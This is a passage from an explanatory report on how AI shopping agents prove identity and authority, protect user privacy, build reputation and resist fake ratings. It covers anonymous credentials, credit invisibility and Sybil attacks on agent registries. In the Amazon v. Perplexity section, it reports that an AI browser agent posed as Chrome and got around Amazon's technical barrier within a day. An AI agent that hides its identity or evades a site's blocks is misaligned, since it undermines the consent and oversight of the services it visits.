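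A bureau that stored every order from every personal agent would be just as tempting a target. After a breach, users could replace their agents' keys much more easily than a Social Security number, but they couldn't undo the exposure of their purchases, including any medicines.

### Whether naming the agent names the user

Flanagan argues that identifying software as an agent need not identify its user, although the information that agents exchange to establish trust could do so. The claim can be set out like this:

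1. A counterparty needs to know only who operates the agent, that somebody authorized the action and that the action is within the permitted limits.
2. The agent can prove these things without naming its user.
3. Nothing else in the dealing reveals who the user is.
4. Nobody can link the dealing to another in which the user gave their name.
5. The counterparty can therefore check the agent and its authority without identifying the user.

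A seller doesn't need to know who is buying a coffee grinder once it has been paid for, but decisions about a house sale or a claim for disability benefits depend on who the person is. Anonymity also conflicts with the demand for an accountable principal whom a victim can sue. Some designers want every action linked to a name. Otsuka and colleagues describe credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner and leave an auditable trail back to a person.

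An agent's signature reveals less about its user when more people share the agent's name. A signature from Meta's Muse shows only that the user is one of Muse's customers. If someone runs an agent at home and publishes its key on their own website, identifying the agent identifies them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) supports using Web Bot Auth to identify the platform that runs an agent, but calls extending it to the platform's individual users an unacceptable privacy risk. Under this approach, customers of large operators have more privacy than people who run their own agents.

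The third premise fails for the grinder because the workshop needs a delivery address. It is more plausible for a downloaded repair manual bought with a single-use virtual card, or for an agent that is only comparing prices. The fourth premise depends on design choices.

### Ways of revealing less

The simplest way to keep counterparties from matching their records is for the agent to use a different identifier with each one, as with personhood credentials. The agent's software can compute each identifier from a secret and the counterparty's name. A workshop and a pharmacy that both send parcels to the user can still match their lists by delivery address.

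A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the example of proving that a person is over 18 without revealing their birth date. The customer's agent could likewise prove that its spending limit covers a $220 order without revealing that the limit is $250, so the seller wouldn't know it could charge $30 more.

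Under *escrowed identity*, a third party holds the user's name and releases it only through a legal process. This would suit the Philadelphia tip line. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's ID could reveal the user's identity only to government authorities, but warn that anyone who obtains it might pass it on, deliberately or by accident. The escrow holder's list of names could also attract thieves. Splitting the decryption key between the holder and a court would help, because neither could open the list alone.

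An *anonymous credential* lets an agent prove that it is authorized and under its limit without revealing which agent it is.

### One anonymous credential, step by step

Suppose a marketplace lets each customer's agent request three quotes a day from its shops, including the workshop. Quotes take the workshop's time, so it wants the limit enforced, but it doesn't need to know who is asking. Cloudflare describes a method based on Anonymous Credit Tokens, a scheme under discussion at the IETF. In simplified form, it works as follows:

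1. The customer logs in to the marketplace. The agent picks a long random number, called a *nullifier*, and disguises it by combining it with another random number.
2. The marketplace certifies the disguised nullifier together with a counter set to 3. The agent removes the disguise, leaving a valid credential for a nullifier the marketplace has never seen.
3. To request a quote, the agent reveals the nullifier and proves that it has a valid credential containing it, with a counter above zero. It keeps the counter itself hidden.
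4. The marketplace checks the proof and makes sure that nobody has used this nullifier before. A copied credential would fail here.
5. The agent sends a new disguised nullifier, and the marketplace certifies it with a counter one lower than before. The mathematics lets it subtract 1 without seeing the counter.
6. The agent uses the new credential for its next request. The marketplace can't tell that the two requests came from the same customer.

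The counter must stay hidden because the marketplace could otherwise give one customer an unusual value, such as 7,316, and recognise them by it later. To prove that it isn't overspending, the agent shows that the number of requests it will have left is a sum of hidden binary digits, such as 2 + 0, which is impossible for a negative number.

In Cloudflare's tests, the server took less than two milliseconds to check a credential and issue the next one, so speed isn't much of an obstacle. Privacy Pass, an older system with single-use tokens, already handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). But the issuer and the checker of an Anonymous Credit Token must share a private key, so a token from Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. An agent also can't make two requests at once, because it must wait for a new credential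 after each one.

A marketplace that suspects an attack can refuse to issue the next credential, which ends the agent's access, but it has to decide while the request is still open. If the customer buys something and falsely disputes the charge six weeks later, the marketplace cannot tell which credential to cancel.

### Reputation needs links

Reputation conflicts with privacy because it exists only if somebody can link a person's dealings. Suppose a customer files one false dispute at each of six shops, and each shop sees a different identifier. Each shop then knows of only one dispute, which could easily be an honest disagreement, and only someone who can link all six can detect the fraud.

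Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, openly accept this drawback. In their draft, an organisation called an *anchor* vets agents by its own rules, such as requiring a registered company or a $100 payment. A website learns that an agent has passed the anchor's checks, but not which agent it is. It can limit how often each agent visits, but it can't block a particular one, audit its behaviour or build a reputation for it. The anchor is responsible for assessing individual agents. If registration is cheap, an operator can get around the visit limits by registering several times. A website may also still recognise an agent by its internet address. An earlier version of the draft used a credential that prevents an agent's visits from being linked to each other unless they exceed its limit.

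Ford and Strauss blame most failures of online accountability on disposable identities rather than on anonymity. If they are right, a pseudonym is enough for accountability as long as each person can get only one. They propose handing out pseudonyms at in-person "pseudonym parties".

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how to issue each person only one pseudonym per marketplace or other "arena". They explain the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice writes her new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she hasn't already had a pseudonym for this arena, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside, which Alice can then show to people she trades with as proof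 that her pseudonym is genuine. The intermediary knows that Alice has a pseudonym but not which one.

Alice can still trade under an ordinary throwaway name, but others will be suspicious of her. In Friedman and Resnick's model, honest traders therefore all choose certified pseudonyms, and they cooperate as well as they would under their real names. Cheats can still get extra pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities. The intermediary may also guess that a new pseudonym is Alice's if it appears just after she asks for one, so she should wait a random time before using it.

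The hardest choice is how large to make an arena. Friedman and Resnick ask whether it should cover eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all of eBay or every auction site. A larger arena gives traders more history to judge by and leaves cheats with fewer places to go. It also links more of each person's activities, which would matter to someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

Shops in an arena for household goods would all see a customer under the same pseudonym, so they could detect one who had cheated six of them, while the customer's pharmacy would see an unrelated pseudonym. This is a better compromise than the personhood credentials that give a customer a different pseudonym on each website, because shops in the same arena can combine their complaints. But the first shop to send the customer a parcel learns whose pseudonym it is and can tell the others. A record keeper should therefore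 answer shops' questions about a pseudonym without showing them the list of purchases behind it.

### Penalising someone nobody can identify

Newer cryptography can keep even the record keeper from linking a person's dealings. In *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), users keep their own reputation on their own devices and can change it only as the rules allow. The paper gives the example of an anonymous Wikipedia editor whose software submits a random-looking ticket with each edit. If a moderator later finds that an edit was vandalism, they post a penalty for its ticket on a public board. The editor's software must check the board for its own tickets and apply any penalties. Before the next edit, it proves that it has checked recently, say within the past 24 hours, and that the editor's reputation is still high enough. Wikipedia never learns who the editor is or which edits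 are theirs.

The same method could deal with a false dispute discovered six weeks after a sale. The workshop would keep the ticket from the order, and an adjudicator would post the penalty after ruling. The penalty would then count against the customer at their next purchase from any shop using the system, though no shop would know what it was for.

Shih and colleagues report that a server can check each proof in under four milliseconds and that the user's device produces it in less than a second. However, the system isn't ready for shops. According to the software's page, *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), the code is only for performance tests and is "full of security vulnerabilities". The design also assumes that users hide their internet addresses and avoid being recognised in other ways. A customer who wanted to contest a penalty would probably have to give up some privacy by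 revealing which order it concerned.

Even a score can identify someone if it comes with exact counts. Few agents will have exactly 799 good dealings out of 998, so two shops that saw those numbers could guess they had the same customer. A proof that the score is above 0.75 and rests on at least 100 dealings would help a shop nearly as much and reveal far less.

None of this stops a banned customer from opening a new account. Shih and colleagues point to identity checks as one remedy. An issuer could check a customer's identity once without linking the check to later actions, but this would still shut out honest people who have no identity documents.

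## Users and agents without papers or a track record

**Exclusion** means that a shop or public office turns away someone honest, or offers them worse terms, because they lack the evidence it asks for. They may have no documents, or documents but no history. They may also have both but fail a check or decline to take it. Each problem needs its own remedy, since a better way to score credit histories doesn't help someone without a birth certificate.

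### No document

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Roughly half of them are children, so fewer would-be shoppers are affected than the total suggests. Around three billion people have no official digital identity they could use online. A registry that enrols people online may be unable to check a paper card that a clerk might accept.

Agents inherit these gaps from the people behind them. If a registry verifies companies in only 40 countries, a developer in any other country can't register, however good their software is. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) at home can create a key in seconds and publish it on their own website for perhaps $10 a year, and the agent's signatures will then be valid. But an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, as Chan and colleagues point out, and shops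 won't recognise this one.

Fixed fees also favour large operators. If vetting costs $500 a year, an operator with 3,000 orders pays 17 cents per order, while a hobbyist with 20 orders pays $25.

### No history

An adult with no record at the national credit bureaus is *credit invisible*. The CFPB's first estimate of this group, in 2015, was 26 million Americans. It distinguished them from the *unscored*, who have a file or some trace of one but too little recent information for a score. The estimate was widely cited for a decade, but it was about twice the true number, according to *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025).

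| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Record and score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The bureau's original sample left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such files appeared to have none. The bureau also made a smaller error in the other direction by counting people as having a record when the only entry was a lender's inquiry. Correcting both errors cut the estimated number of credit-invisible people in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. The share of adults with a score hardly changed, so a lender that required a score would have turned away nearly as many people as the first estimate implied. Most of them had a file, but it was too thin or too old to score.

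About 7 million American adults had no credit record in 2020, but every agent starts without a history. A new agent's beta reputation score is 0.50 because it has no ratings yet, so a shop can learn almost nothing from the score. Shops also have reason to be wary of new agents, since a cheat that has just changed its name looks new too.

Whether a shop should refuse newcomers depends largely on its profit margin. If a workshop makes $60 on an honest order and loses $220 on a bad one, it profits from serving newcomers as long as fewer than 21% of their orders are bad (60/280). A shop that makes only $5 on a $220 item loses money if more than about 2% are bad (5/225). New agents will therefore find it hardest to buy from sellers with thin margins, even if nearly all the agents are honest.

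Some new agents also have an easier start than others because shops already know the company behind them. Shops had never dealt with Muse when it launched, but they knew Meta. A record that names the operator therefore helps a new product from an established firm, but not a student's agent with no known company behind it, even if its model is equally good.

### A check that fails

The best evidence on failed checks comes from a food ration programme in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops, and some of the grain was going missing before it reached them. The state began to require a fingerprint match against Aadhaar, India's national system of identity numbers linked to fingerprints and iris scans. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on this change in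 an area with about 15 million recipients. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 introduced the check early and 45 kept the old procedure for longer.

The fingerprint check alone did not reduce grain losses on average. It can stop someone from collecting an invented person's ration, but it can't stop a shopkeeper from giving a real customer less than the books show. About 23% of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the check began, and the value of their rations fell by about 10%. Part of that loss came from missing paperwork, because some of these households had nothing for the machine to match.

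The savings came later, when the state used the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock and reduced the next delivery accordingly. Much less grain went missing. But some shopkeepers no longer had the grain shown in the records and passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. Between a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain supplied came out of genuine recipients' rations. The state didn't randomise this change, so the estimate comes from comparing the months before and after.

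Checks on agents could go wrong in similar ways. An operator that files a false dispute under its real name will pass every identity check. If a record keeper lowers that operator's spending limit as a penalty, its honest customers will have orders refused too, much as ration customers bore the loss of the shopkeepers' missing stock.

Each additional lookup also makes a technical failure more likely. To accept the grinder order, the workshop may need to look up the operator's key and the status of three grants. If each lookup independently fails 1% of the time, about 4% of honest orders fail (1 − 0.99⁴). A shopper can try again an hour later, but someone whose agent is filing an appeal on the last day may lose the right to appeal.

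Some people could pass a check but refuse to take it, such as a frightened witness or someone hiding a job search from their employer.

Disabled people who depend on an agent have more to lose than most users. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, and Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents skip them in exchange for showing an ID. A blind customer whose agent has no ID would still face a puzzle they can't see. If a shop blocks the agent altogether, the blind customer may be unable to buy anything, whereas a sighted customer can use the ordinary page. The shop could make an exception for disabled customers, but asking for proof would force them to reveal a medical condition to the shop.

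### When a few networks decide

Small shops usually admit agents according to the default settings of a security company or card network. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and in August 2025 it introduced a category of "signed agents", which operators apply to join. If Cloudflare rejects an operator by mistake, the operator may have trouble at a large share of the web's shops, even though none of them has had a bad experience with its agents. Shops can change the default settings, but a two-person workshop has little reason to study them.

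Email shows how this can develop. Anyone may run a mail server, but a few companies run most people's inboxes, and they distrust servers with little history because spammers keep starting new ones. In 2022 the Spanish programmer Carlos Fenollosa announced that he was giving up his own server after 23 years because large providers kept rejecting his messages or treating them as spam, even though they followed the open standards. His is only one case, and the providers are trying to stop real spam.

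Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates for agents could support warnings about agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn about unencrypted sites. The browser warnings would have hurt small sites much more if Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, had not begun issuing free certificates automatically in 2015. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain, which software can do for almost nothing. Checking who owns a company takes documents and often a person's time, so someone would have to pay for that check if agent certificates were to include it and still be free to applicants.

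### What Amazon and Perplexity have settled

The main court case on whether agents must announce themselves concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on the user's instructions. Every browser sends websites a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon had no simple way to tell the assistant from a human shopper. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon added a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon sued that November.

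In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, finding "strong evidence" that the company had violated the federal anti-hacking law, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The anti-hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that the user was the person accessing Amazon and the assistant was a tool. Perplexity had compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon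 replied that Perplexity itself described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, but it is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Because the ruling concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law and its Californian equivalent. The court might rule differently on an agent that contacted Amazon directly from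 its operator's servers.

The ruling doesn't settle whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon can still require this in its terms of service, and a contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. It won an appeal over the anti-hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

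The ruling may also shift the legal risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Comet's users, since the court held that they were the ones accessing Amazon's computers. A shopper who had never read Amazon's terms could then breach them because of how a browser identified itself.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On September 21, a day after it started blocking Muse, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon objected to Muse partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, but Meta declined.

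Agents have little reason to identify themselves if shops respond by blocking them. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon has set a rule against ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI agent that does identify itself. Browsers have long faced a similar problem. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Even Chrome's user-agent string includes names associated with Firefox and Safari.

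Amazon says it needs to know which visitors are agents to protect its customers, and prompt injection makes this a reasonable concern. But Amazon also earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore. A shop would have a more convincing case for requiring identification if it admitted agents that were willing to identify themselves.

### Serving agents that show no ID

Chan and colleagues recommend a middle course for agents without IDs. Services could limit how often such agents make requests but should still serve them. IDs are most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, such as by moving money or contacting people. The argument for this approach can be put in four steps:

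1. Many agents without a recognised ID are honest, and lack one because of cost, location or how they run.
2. For some requests, the worst outcome costs a service less than it would lose by turning honest agents away.
3. The service can keep the total cost low by limiting the size and number of requests.
4. It should therefore serve unidentified agents within those limits.

The workshop can easily apply this to price checks, which cost it a fraction of a cent in computing. It could also sell a grinder to an unidentified agent if the buyer couldn't reverse the payment, but an honest customer would then have no easy way to get a refund.

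The third step is questionable because a service can't limit each agent to three requests a day unless it knows which requests come from the same agent, which is difficult when agents have no ID. Internet addresses are a rough substitute, but an attacker can rent thousands of them. If the workshop spends five minutes on each custom quote and someone sends 500 requests from 500 addresses, it will need more than 41 hours to answer them, even though each request is harmless on its own. False tips sent to the Philadelphia police in the same way could do more damage by making the true ones harder to find.

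The workshop could set one limit for all unidentified agents together, such as ten quotes a day. It would then spend at most 50 minutes a day on these quotes, but an attacker could use up all ten early in the morning. Honest agents without IDs would be shut out again, so the abuse would mostly harm them.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best positioned to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). This is a good reason to let each site set its own limits, since a workshop, for example, knows how much work it takes to prepare a quote, but it is a weaker reason for a network to apply one rule to millions of sites. The proposal by Chan and colleagues works well for requests that software can answer at almost no expense. When a person has to read each request, an unidentified agent needs some other way to show that its request is worth that person's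 time.

### Ways in for newcomers

**Graded access** means letting an agent do more as the evidence about it grows. Suppose several shops share a record, let a new agent spend up to $50 per order, and double the limit after every five orders without a problem. The table compares an agent run from home, which places one order a week, to an operator whose agents place 3,000 orders a year.

| Limit per order | Good orders needed | Home-run agent | Large operator |
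|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | At once | At once |
| $100 | 5 | 5 weeks | Less than a day |
| $200 | 10 | 10 weeks | About a day |
| $400 | 15 | 15 weeks | About two days |

The agent run from home needs nearly four months to qualify for a $220 grinder, while the large operator needs a weekend. Letting the operator qualify that fast is also unsafe, because a false dispute may not appear until weeks after a sale. If the shops waited six weeks before counting an order as good, the operator would need a little over six weeks and the agent run from home would need 21 weeks. Shops would also have to limit the number of orders at each stage, or an operator could place hundreds of $50 orders on its first day.

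Low limits on a new agent's first orders cap a shop's loss on each one, but they don't suit every shop. The workshop sells nothing for as little as $50, so a new agent would have to build a record elsewhere. Other shops would have to take the risk of its first orders and report the results. Someone who needs an agent for one large purchase, such as a wheelchair, may never place enough small orders to qualify.

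A **deposit** works on the first day. A new agent could put down $220, which the workshop would return after six weeks if nothing went wrong. Someone who borrowed the money on a credit card at 20% interest would pay about $5 in interest. The larger problem is that the student with $300 could make only one such purchase at a time, and people with no savings couldn't make any. A dishonest workshop might also invent a complaint to keep the deposit, so somebody independent would have to hold the money and decide disputes.

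In **vouching**, an established party accepts some of the risk of dealing with a newcomer. A software host could vouch for small developers on its service, or a disability charity could vouch for its members' agents. The party that vouches should lose money or standing if the newcomer cheats, since the people who wrote the letters that misled Lewis Tappan risked nothing. The possible loss gives the voucher a reason to investigate newcomers, but also to refuse anyone who looks unusual.

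Vouching helps people who already have connections. In *Becoming Credit Visible* (2017), the CFPB found that about a quarter of Americans got their first credit record with someone else's help, for example through a joint account or a relative's credit card. The share was about 30% in higher-income neighbourhoods and 15% in lower-income ones. A developer who knows nobody at an established firm would probably have the same disadvantage.

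Record keepers could also use other kinds of data. Some American lenders consider rent and utility payments for applicants without an ordinary credit history. A new agent could offer results from an independent test, its operator's record in another business or, with permission, its user's history with a payment company. Tests cost money and measure skill better than honesty. Payment histories reveal more about the user. Extra data can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Consumer advocates in the United States have opposed full reporting of utility payments, partly because poor households often fall behind on winter heating bills and catch up in spring.

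Someone with no documents, savings, contacts or useful data would gain nothing from any of these remedies. A coffee grinder shop may decide to do without such customers, but a housing office can't send a tenant with a broken boiler to a competitor. It has to pay staff to handle these requests by phone or at a counter, without checking the agent. A tenant who can't use either and relies on an agent needs something more, such as a home visit where staff confirm the arrangement once and register the agent's key for later requests.

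## Faking a good record

Under graded access, an agent run from home may need months of honest orders before a shop will sell it a $220 grinder. If a record keeper accepted reports from anyone, the agent's operator could invent those orders in an afternoon. The record keeper has to decide whose reports count without shutting out honest newcomers.

### Four kinds of manipulation

In a **Sybil attack**, one party pretends to be many. An agent's operator might create 50 fake shops that each report a perfect order from the agent. In **collusion**, separate parties agree to misreport. For example, ten real shops might praise one another's agents. A **paid review** comes from a real customer whom the seller has rewarded for a good rating. A **false complaint** reports misconduct that never happened. A rival might file one to take an agent's customers, or a shop might file one to keep a deposit.

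Binding each reviewer to one principal would expose the 50 pretend shops, but colluding shops and paid reviewers would pass because they are real. Requiring proof of purchase stops a rival who never bought anything, but a paid reviewer usually has a genuine receipt. A defence has to fit the weakness it addresses, and *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, classifies attacks by the part of the system they target. Attackers can also combine methods, as when one person uses 50 accounts to file 50 false complaints.

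### Why counting endorsements fails

An agent with one good dealing and four bad ones has a beta score of 2/7, or 0.29. If its operator adds 50 invented good dealings, which costs nothing when new identities are free, the score rises to 52/57, or 0.91.

An obvious repair is to give more weight to reviewers who have good records themselves. But the 50 fakes can praise one another, so they will have good records too. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no refinement of this kind can work. Their theorem covers every *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that looks only at the pattern of who endorsed whom and would give the same scores if everybody swapped names. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

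1. Somebody in the network, say Alice, has the highest score.
2. An attacker creates one fake identity for each participant and copies every endorsement, producing a mirror image of the whole network.
3. The fake Alice now has exactly the same pattern of endorsements as the real one.
4. A symmetric rule can't tell the two apart, so it gives them the same score.

The only symmetric rules that escape are useless ones, such as giving everybody the same score.

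An asymmetric rule treats some participants differently from the start, usually by measuring trust from the viewpoint of whoever is asking. The workshop would begin with the shops it already knows, and the attacker's mirror image has no links to them. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls this personalization necessary for a Sybil-proof system. Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which rules based on paths or flows through a network resist Sybils. The drawback is that there is no longer a single public score, so two shops can get different answers about the same agent.

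One such rule is *maximum flow*. Trust moves along the links between participants like water through pipes, and the narrowest pipes limit how much arrives. Under this rule, no fake can score higher than the attacker who made it. But the fakes' scores add up, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. If the workshop would trust the attacker with $10, it might also trust each of 100 fakes with $10, and lose $1,000.

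### An open registry with free identities

ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents, runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together and no single company controls. It describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file about it. The reputation registry stores feedback as a number with up to two labels. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as repeating an agent's work to see whether the result matches.

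An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorize a customer before that customer could leave feedback. This would have kept out complaints from strangers, but an agent could have authorized only fake customers of its own. In the version that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator. An owner can get around this by rating the agent from a new wallet (a blockchain account).

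*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, examines every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The validation registry was not yet running on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
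| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found that only 67 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum listed a service. The paper's summary describes these services as live, but the count covers agents whose file declares a service, so fewer may actually answer a request. The paper also found that a single client had written 65.82% of the feedback. Registrations have continued anyway, and exceeded 550,000 by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

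The reputation registry has no official score, but it offers a function that averages whichever ratings the user selects. One more rating of 100 would lift the median agent's average above 90. Posting that rating costs $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among the agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of posting a rating there.

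Destroying a good record was just as easy, because the registry accepted almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still shift an average by posting several fake ratings. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 can reach 90 with four perfect ones. Using the median instead of the average also helps, until fake ratings outnumber honest ones.

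At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a task. Reviewers could attach a proof of payment, but the system didn't check it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without one.

### How far to believe the Sybil figures

Every new wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. If one account had funded several reviewers' wallets, directly or through other accounts, they treated those reviewers as a group.

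A shared funder is a reason for suspicion, but not proof. A cryptocurrency exchange can pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and an enthusiast might give friends their first few cents. Xiong and colleagues therefore call the groups *candidate* campaigns. The percentages for BNB Smart Chain are also based on only 76 reviewers.

The behaviour of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets were never used again. The main test leaves out these wallets because they were funded through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The test can therefore miss fake reviewers as well as wrongly flag real ones.

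Coordinated ratings can also lower an agent's score. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total, most of them scores of 70. For agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered the score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these reviewers could belong to an automated rating service that grades every agent it finds. Even so, their ratings would be one party's opinion counted many times, which is enough to make the averages useless.

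Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment that the system can verify, and capping each funder's influence. The cap matters even without fakes, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. It would make an attacker work harder, but the attacker could fund each wallet from a different source.

### Trust that starts from the buyer's own payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses payments instead of ratings to rank sellers on x402, a protocol through which software pays for web services as it uses them. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC. In their system, a buyer trusts a new seller only through sellers the buyer already pays.

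Suppose a customer's assistant has paid $10 to a map service and $5 to a translation service, and is considering a weather service it has never used. A second buyer has paid $8 to the map service and $6 to the weather service. Under the maximum-flow rule, the route through the map service and this buyer carries $6 of trust, the smallest of $10, $8 and $6. A third buyer has paid $7 to the translation service and $9 to the weather service, which adds $5, the smallest of $5, $7 and $9. The weather service gets a score of $11. Its score can't exceed $15, however many other buyers it has, because all the trust starts from the $15 the assistant has spent.

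Suppose the weather service is a fraud and its owner invents customers for it. These fake customers can pay the weather service any amount, since the owner gets the money back and loses only the fees. But they gain trust only if they have also paid the map service or the translation service, which keep the money. To gain the full $15 of trust, the fakes must pay $10 to the map service and $5 to the translation service. Splitting the payments among a thousand fakes doesn't reduce the total.

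The proof assumes that the attacker controls neither of the companies the assistant already uses. A dishonest map service could refund the fakes' payments and sell trust to anybody. The attack may also cost less than it seems to, because the attacker may have a use for the maps and translations it buys.

Ramji and colleagues tested several rules on 66 million payments made between March and August 2026. The payments were worth $6.1 million in total, and the median was one cent. They computed rankings from 90 days of data, then checked which new seller each buyer paid next. They also calculated how much a fraudulent seller would have to spend to rank first for all the buyers in the test.

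| Rule for ranking new sellers | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of faking first place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's sellers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The maximum-flow rule from the example predicts badly because many sellers reach the cap and tie. The *amplified* rule avoids most ties by counting the buyer's payment to the map service once for each map-service customer who also uses the new seller. This removes the $15 cap, though fakes must still spend a real dollar for each dollar of trust. Weighing payments differently raised the amplified rule's accuracy to 23.6%.

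Counting shared customers predicts about as well as the amplified rule, but a fake account can become a shared customer with one tiny payment. Faking first place would cost 0.9% of the tested buyers' combined spending of $41,331, compared with 20% under the amplified rule. Counting all customers looks very secure in the table only because overtaking the most popular seller takes millions of fake payments, but getting into the top 25 would cost $310.

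An attacker can also target a single victim. Ranking first for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291 under the amplified rule, compared with $1.86 with shared customers. A fraud that could take $1,000 from that buyer would still be profitable.

The prediction test shows only which seller a buyer paid next, and a buyer can pay a popular seller and regret it. About half of the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment, which might mean that the buyer was disappointed or needed the service only once. The test also covers only 813 of 136,646 buyers, because few buyers came back within a month and tried an established seller that was new to them. Circle also has a commercial interest, because most of these payments are in USDC and it gains if agents find it safer to trade this way.

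The workshop has the reverse problem because it is a seller judging a buyer. It could look at which other shops its trouble-free customers use, then check whether the new agent has bought from those shops too. But card payments are private, unlike x402 payments, which are on public ledgers, so only a card network or a large payment company could run this check for the workshop. An agent with no purchase history would still have no score.

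### Limiting losses and false complaints

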